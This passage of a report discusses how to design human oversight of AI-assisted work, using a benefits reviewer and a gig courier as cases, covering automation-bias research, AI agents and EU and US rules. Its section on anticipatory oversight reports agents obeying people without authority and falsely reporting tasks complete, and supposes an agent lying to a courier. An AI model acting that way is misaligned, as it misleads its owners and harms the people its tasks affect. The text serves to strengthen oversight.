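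## Arranging the work so that people keep control and know its purpose

The reviewer's manager has to change the job itself to make the next family safer, because helping the reviewer recover won't do that. In the courier's case, the platform and the client would have to change the job. The measures below are in roughly the order a worker would encounter them. Most of the evidence comes from laboratory tasks, and every measure has a drawback for someone.

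### Before the work starts

A platform should tell the courier what each errand is for, who is paying and whether an AI agent set the task. A benefits office should tell the reviewer what the software looks for, how often it is wrong and which mistakes she is there to catch.

People respond to knowing the purpose of their work. For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2013), Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner hired about 2,500 online workers to mark cells in images. They told some that they were marking tumour cells for medical researchers, gave others no reason, and told the rest that nobody would keep the results. Workers who were told the medical purpose were more likely to take the job and marked more images, while those who expected their work to be discarded marked less accurately. The experiment did not test whether workers would notice a harmful purpose.

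Honest clients lose some privacy by stating their purpose, and dishonest ones will invent one. The platform therefore also has to verify clients and screen their postings, much as researchers screened the listings on RentAHuman. A written purpose is useful even if it is false, because the courier can compare it with the task and an investigator can later prove that the client lied. Police forces and armies sometimes have to keep a purpose secret, but they can still say what the work will not involve and who may answer questions about it.

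The office also has to decide how many cases one person handles. It can find the minimum time a case needs by having experienced staff decide cases from full files. It then has to cap the caseload to match, because otherwise the minimum only makes the working day longer. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, list workload and task complexity among the factors that psychologists think cause automation bias. Charvi Rastogi and colleagues tested the effect of time in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022) and found that people with longer to decide were less likely to go along with an AI system's wrong prediction. But extra time is the most expensive measure here, because the office pays for it in wages.

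### While the person decides

The auditor's test in which the reviewer decides before she sees the software's recommendation can also become her normal way of working.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos had 199 people swap ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates, with suggestions from a simulated AI. Some had to choose before seeing the suggestion, wait for it or ask for it. They followed fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. Participants tended to like the most effective designs least.

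Deciding first can also make people stubborn. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed. Laux and Ruschemeier warn about this kind of overcorrection because dismissing good advice harms the people affected by the decision.

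Deciding first therefore makes most sense where wrongly approving the AI's recommendation does more harm than wrongly rejecting it. In the benefits office, a wrong approval leaves a family without money, while a wrong rejection means the office pays somebody for a few weeks too long. The office can limit the stubbornness by sending every disagreement to a second reviewer. Deciding first doesn't help with tasks that a person can't do unaided, such as finding a pattern in millions of bank transfers.

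Planting errors, another of the auditor's tests, can also train reviewers to catch mistakes. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) taught people to run a simulated spacecraft's air supply with an aid that diagnosed faults. People who had seen the aid give wrong diagnoses during training checked its advice more thoroughly than people who had only been told it could fail, although even the first group did not check everything.

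Testing staff with planted errors takes time from real cases and can make them feel spied on. The office should tell them that it plants errors, show them the same day what they missed, and keep the results out of their appraisals. Staff who fear the results may start rejecting anything unusual, which would raise their test scores but lead them to make worse decisions.

### When something looks wrong

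A refusal should stop the action until a second person has looked at the file, and nobody should lose pay or standing for refusing. A courier should be able to drop a doubtful errand without damaging his rating, and the client should pay him for the distance already covered.

Aviation provides some evidence that removing penalties changes what people do. Denmark passed a law in 2001 that let air traffic controllers report their own mistakes confidentially and without punishment. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. Reporting a mistake is easier than refusing an instruction, so the effect on refusals could well be smaller.

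Some people will refuse work because they are lazy or want to slow things down. If an office responds by requiring a written reason only for rejections, approving becomes the easier choice. Asking for a one-line reason for both approvals and rejections would be fairer.

Finally, the worker should know the name of the person who answers for the system. But a reviewer who believes that her manager is responsible for everything might check less carefully. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students who expected to justify their accuracy or overall performance made fewer automation errors.

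The office can avoid making the caseworker a scapegoat by having her and her manager answer different questions. She explains how she checked a file, and he explains why the office uses the software, how often it makes mistakes and why she has five minutes to check each file. His name should appear on the letter to the claimant. He also needs the power to switch the system off, or he too will be blamed for something he can't control.

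### Asking workers what the job is like

A manager who has made these changes still has to find out how they feel to the people doing the work. Devitt proposes an addition to the critical decision method, in which an interviewer takes somebody back through one difficult decision step by step. Her questions cover three subjects:

- **Responsibility.** At which points did you feel responsible, and when exactly did that stop? How did you work out which person or system was responsible?
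- **Agency.** Where did you feel free to apply your own considerations, and where did you not?
- **Capability.** At which points did you feel that you had the skills, knowledge and ability to decide?

For each subject, the interviewer also asks which features of the process affected the feeling. The reviewer might answer that she felt responsible on her first morning but stopped feeling that way when she found that she could not open a file, and a designer would then know what to fix. Devitt recommends using the questions before a system goes into service, together with standard measures of how well people understand the situation.

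Devitt reports no trial of the questions. The answers also describe feelings, which can overstate or understate a person's control or responsibility. For example, officer cadets in a simulation claimed less responsibility when an AI advised them, though they still made the decisions. An employer should therefore compare the answers with records of what people could see and do. It should also keep the interviews separate from disciplinary files, since a frank answer could sound like a confession.

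Her other tool is a scorecard that the Centre for Work Health and Safety in New South Wales published in 2021 for any workplace that introduces AI. It is based on Australia's AI ethics principles, a review of research, and consultations with employers, regulators and safety specialists. It groups risks under the human condition, worker safety and oversight, and covers three stages, from the initial idea through development to use. The employer rates each risk.

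In one example, a firm stops its safety checks because a new product has run for six months without an incident. In another, managers decide whom to fire using a tool meant to improve workflow. In a third, an organisation has no offline way to test whether the system's predictions are right. Devitt applies the third example to an army whose staff pass AI-generated orders up the chain of command with no way to verify them. The reviewer's office has the same weakness.

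Devitt also draws on the long-standing finding that demanding jobs cause more strain when people have little control over them. This supports letting the reviewer set the order and pace of her cases within the daily cap. The scorecard's main limitation is that the employer fills it in. A manager who wants the software has a reason to rate its risks low, so staff should rate them separately.

### Setting rules before an AI agent acts

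These measures suit decisions that come one at a time, but an AI agent may take dozens of small steps an hour. For such cases, Baum and colleagues propose anticipatory oversight, in which the person in charge of the agent sets the rules before it acts, inspects the results and revises the rules.

When a manager delegates work to a subordinate, the manager can ask whether she sees why something matters, and correct her if she doesn't. The subordinate also learns a great deal from colleagues that nobody writes down. An AI agent has no such workplace training, and talking to it may not reliably change how it behaves, so its owner has to spell out much more in advance.

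Suppose an honest repair shop uses an agent to hire couriers. Its instructions would have four kinds of content:

1. **Purposes.** Return repaired phones to their owners.
2. **Limits.** Spend no more than €40 on a job, and never ask anyone to collect a parcel in another person's name.
3. **Considerations.** Couriers should understand what they are carrying and for whom.
4. **Escalation conditions.** Stop and ask the shop's owner if a courier questions a job, or if three errands go to the same address.

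The third item is for situations no exact rule covers. The fourth involves a person again at points the owner chose beforehand. The owner can test the draft on simulated jobs, then read each week's records for patterns across many errands. Tripwires, spending caps and restricted access to tools should enforce the rules even if the agent is inclined to break them.

Baum and colleagues describe four ways in which this can fail:

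| Failure | In the repair shop | Who has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The owner never wrote that couriers should know what they carry | The owner |
| Translation | She wrote it, but the software could not turn it into something the agent follows | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent received the rule and lied to a courier anyway | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody read the records, or nobody could make sense of them | The owner in the first case, the provider in the second |

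Baum and colleagues hold people answerable for harms they had a chance to guard against, so on their view the owner may still have to explain the harm even when the provider is at fault.

No trial has tested the whole scheme, and the evidence on current agents is discouraging. Baum and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, who attacked working agents and recorded eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who had no authority over them, and some reported a task as complete when it wasn't. A false report like this would mislead an owner who reads only the agent's report, so she should also check payments and couriers' messages.

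The scheme can also turn into what Baum and colleagues call oversight theatre, in which a firm keeps polished rules and inspection records that change nothing. It takes a lot of the owner's time, and Baum and colleagues' account of responsibility covers one person in charge, not an office where several people share the job. The scheme also does little for a courier whose client is dishonest, because a fraudster could write excellent instructions for a fraud.

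### What the law requires in December 2026

The EU's AI Act divides duties between providers, who develop a system and put it on the market or into service, and deployers, who use it. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on its output. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

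The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, keep the system's logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a serious risk. If a listed high-risk system helps to make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people. Before using a high-risk system, employers must inform the workers who will be "subject to" it. This requirement plainly protects workers whom the software schedules or rates, but it less clearly covers a reviewer who works with the software.

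Neither article applies yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, which include deciding who gets public benefits. For AI in products that other safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the change took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for the listed uses would have begun.

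Systems already in use before the new dates are exempt from the rules unless their design changes significantly. But public authorities must make even unchanged systems comply by 2 August 2030. If the reviewer's office installed its software this year, it may therefore have more than three and a half years to comply.

The courier gets one protection sooner. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. It does not require anyone to tell the courier what the parcel is for.

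Laux and Ruschemeier criticise the clause on automation bias because it puts the duty on the provider, when it should fall at least partly on the deployer. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but the bias occurs in the deployer's office, where someone else sets the workload. They fear that providers will treat the clause as a duty to print a warning. They argue that courts should demand measures that work, and that deployers should share the duty under Article 26.

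Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the clause to be hard to enforce. Awareness is a state of mind, and one bad approval does not prove bias, because careful people make mistakes too. Often nobody knows for certain what the correct decision was. Experts would probably have to examine the working conditions and time stamps. Laux and Ruschemeier question why the Act names one bias and leaves out others, such as algorithm aversion. They suggest that the technical standards under the Act refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the duties can change as the evidence does.

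The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024) covers platforms that organise people's work, including that of couriers. It requires them to explain their automated systems and to have a human make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account. A worker can demand a review of such a decision, and the platform must answer within two weeks. Platforms must also let workers contact each other privately, which would help couriers deceived by the same client. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. In a country that missed the deadline, a courier may have to wait for these protections, because a directive generally doesn't bind private companies until national law implements it.

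The directive also protects the people who oversee a platform's software. They must have the authority to override it, and the platform may not dismiss or discipline them for doing their job. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no ban on such retaliation. The Act extends the EU's whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act, but an overseer who refuses to follow a system's decision would not be reporting a breach.

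The AI Act excludes systems used only for military purposes. The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as updated in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It calls for realistic testing, trained operators, controls they can understand, and senior officials' review of many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but it does not require a human to approve each attack. The directive concerns weapon systems, so it may not cover software that only recommends targets to an analyst.

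British soldiers may have some protection through the courts. Devitt quotes the Supreme Court, which said in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) that a breach of the duty of care is easier to establish when the failure lies in decisions about training or equipment made before deployment. Giving operators software they can't check might count as such a decision, though no court appears to have ruled on this.

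International rules are further away. At a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons that ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, governments gave a group of experts two years to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). They did not agree to negotiate a treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and the convention works by consensus.

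Most of these rules protect the people affected by a decision, and help the person who carries it out only as a means to that end:

| Rule | Protection for the person who carries out the decision | Protection for those it affects |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Must be able to understand, override and stop the system | Yes, this is its aim |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Training, authority and support, but no limit on caseload | Yes, including notice that the system is in use |
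| AI Act, Article 50 | Learns that an AI is giving the instructions | The same notice, if the AI deals with them directly |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes, both for workers and for those who oversee the software | None for a client's victims |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Training and usable controls, but no right to refuse | Indirect, through testing and review |
| Geneva mandate of 2026 | None yet | None yet |

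No rule in the table requires a client to tell a worker the purpose of a task, and none sets a minimum time for a decision.

### Whether requiring a human makes things worse

Ben Green thinks that laws of this kind can do harm. For *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that rely on people to correct a system's mistakes. He argues from research on automation that people mostly can't do this, so requiring it gives false comfort. An agency can justify a faulty system by promising that a human will check it, and the agency and its supplier can blame that person when the system fails.

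He would require the agency to show, before using an algorithm, that the decision is suitable for one, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then have a say on both.

Green is right about the reviewer's original job. Her office could probably add a slide about automation bias to her training, point to the reject button and claim progress towards the AI Act's requirements, without her catching any more errors than before. His argument is weaker against tested oversight. People's performance varies a great deal with their information and experience, and an Israeli intelligence officer reportedly caught a serious mistake because he could open the spreadsheet behind it. Green's objection is best taken as a reason to demand evidence that a human check works before relying on it.

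If the evidence is bad, one honest option is to give up the software. In February 2020 a court in The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that linked official records to flag people who might be committing benefit fraud, because the law behind it did not adequately protect privacy. But officials working alone also make mistakes, and they take longer. The office should compare error rates with and without the software, and lean towards giving it up where its mistakes are serious and hard to undo.

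An office can also keep the software and remove the person who approves its decisions in name only. Nobody would then have to sign decisions she can't judge, and a claimant would know that her complaint was with the office. But automation can also remove checks that people were really making. Before Australia's Robodebt scheme, officers investigated mismatches in people's income records by hand. Once the government automated the work, the number of letters reportedly rose from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week, and people had to disprove debts that nobody had checked.

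European data protection law also limits this option. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation generally gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, with exceptions such as when a law allows these decisions and provides safeguards. An office might keep a nominal reviewer to stay outside that rule. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, when it ruled in *SCHUFA* that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

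The reviewer's office could let software continue payments on its own but allow only a person to stop them. A family may lose its home if the office stops its payments by mistake, whereas continuing them by mistake costs the office money.

### The reviewer's job, redesigned

Suppose a trial shows that a competent person needs five minutes to review a claimant's file. At that speed, 120 cases take ten hours rather than one hour. If she spends six hours a day on cases and one hour on breaks, questions and feedback, she can decide 72 cases a day.

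The figures below are based on the assumptions that the software gets one recommendation in ten wrong and that she finds 80 per cent of its mistakes when she has the file. Both rates are invented, and an office would have to measure its own.

| | Old job | New job |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in six hours | 720 | 72, including 3 planted ones |
| What she sees first | The recommendation | The file |
| Wrong recommendations among the real cases | 72 | About 7 |
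| Mistakes she catches | None, except by luck | 5 or 6 |
| Reviewers needed for 720 real recommendations a day | 1 | 11 |

Eleven salaries are a large expense, but the cost of each mistake caught is small compared with a lost month of benefits. At €30 an hour, five minutes per case cost €2.50, so 100 cases cost €250. If those cases contain ten mistakes and she catches eight, the office spends about €31 for each wrongful stop she prevents. If the software were wrong only once in 100 cases, each mistake she caught would cost about €310, and the office might do better to spend some of the money on helping claimants to appeal. She will also reject some correct recommendations, and reviewing those a second time adds to the cost.

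An office that can afford only three reviewers can decide 207 real cases a day. The other 513 payments should continue until somebody has time to read the files. This reverses the old arrangement, in which the office decided how many payments to stop and the reviewer had to keep up. The office will pay some people who aren't entitled, and the manager should say openly how much that costs.

Even with eleven reviewers, about 14 of the 72 wrong recommendations each day would get through. A letter giving the reasons and a month to object before any payment stops would catch some of those.

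Two of the three planted cases each day should contain a mistake and one should be sound. Over 20 working days, the reviewer sees 40 planted mistakes. If she catches 32 of them, her true detection rate is probably between 65 and 90 per cent, which is precise enough to show whether the job is possible. The office should decide before it starts what rate it would accept, and publish the figure. If she and her colleagues catch only about 12 in 40, five minutes with the file is not enough, and the office should find out what the files lack or stop using the software to end people's payments.
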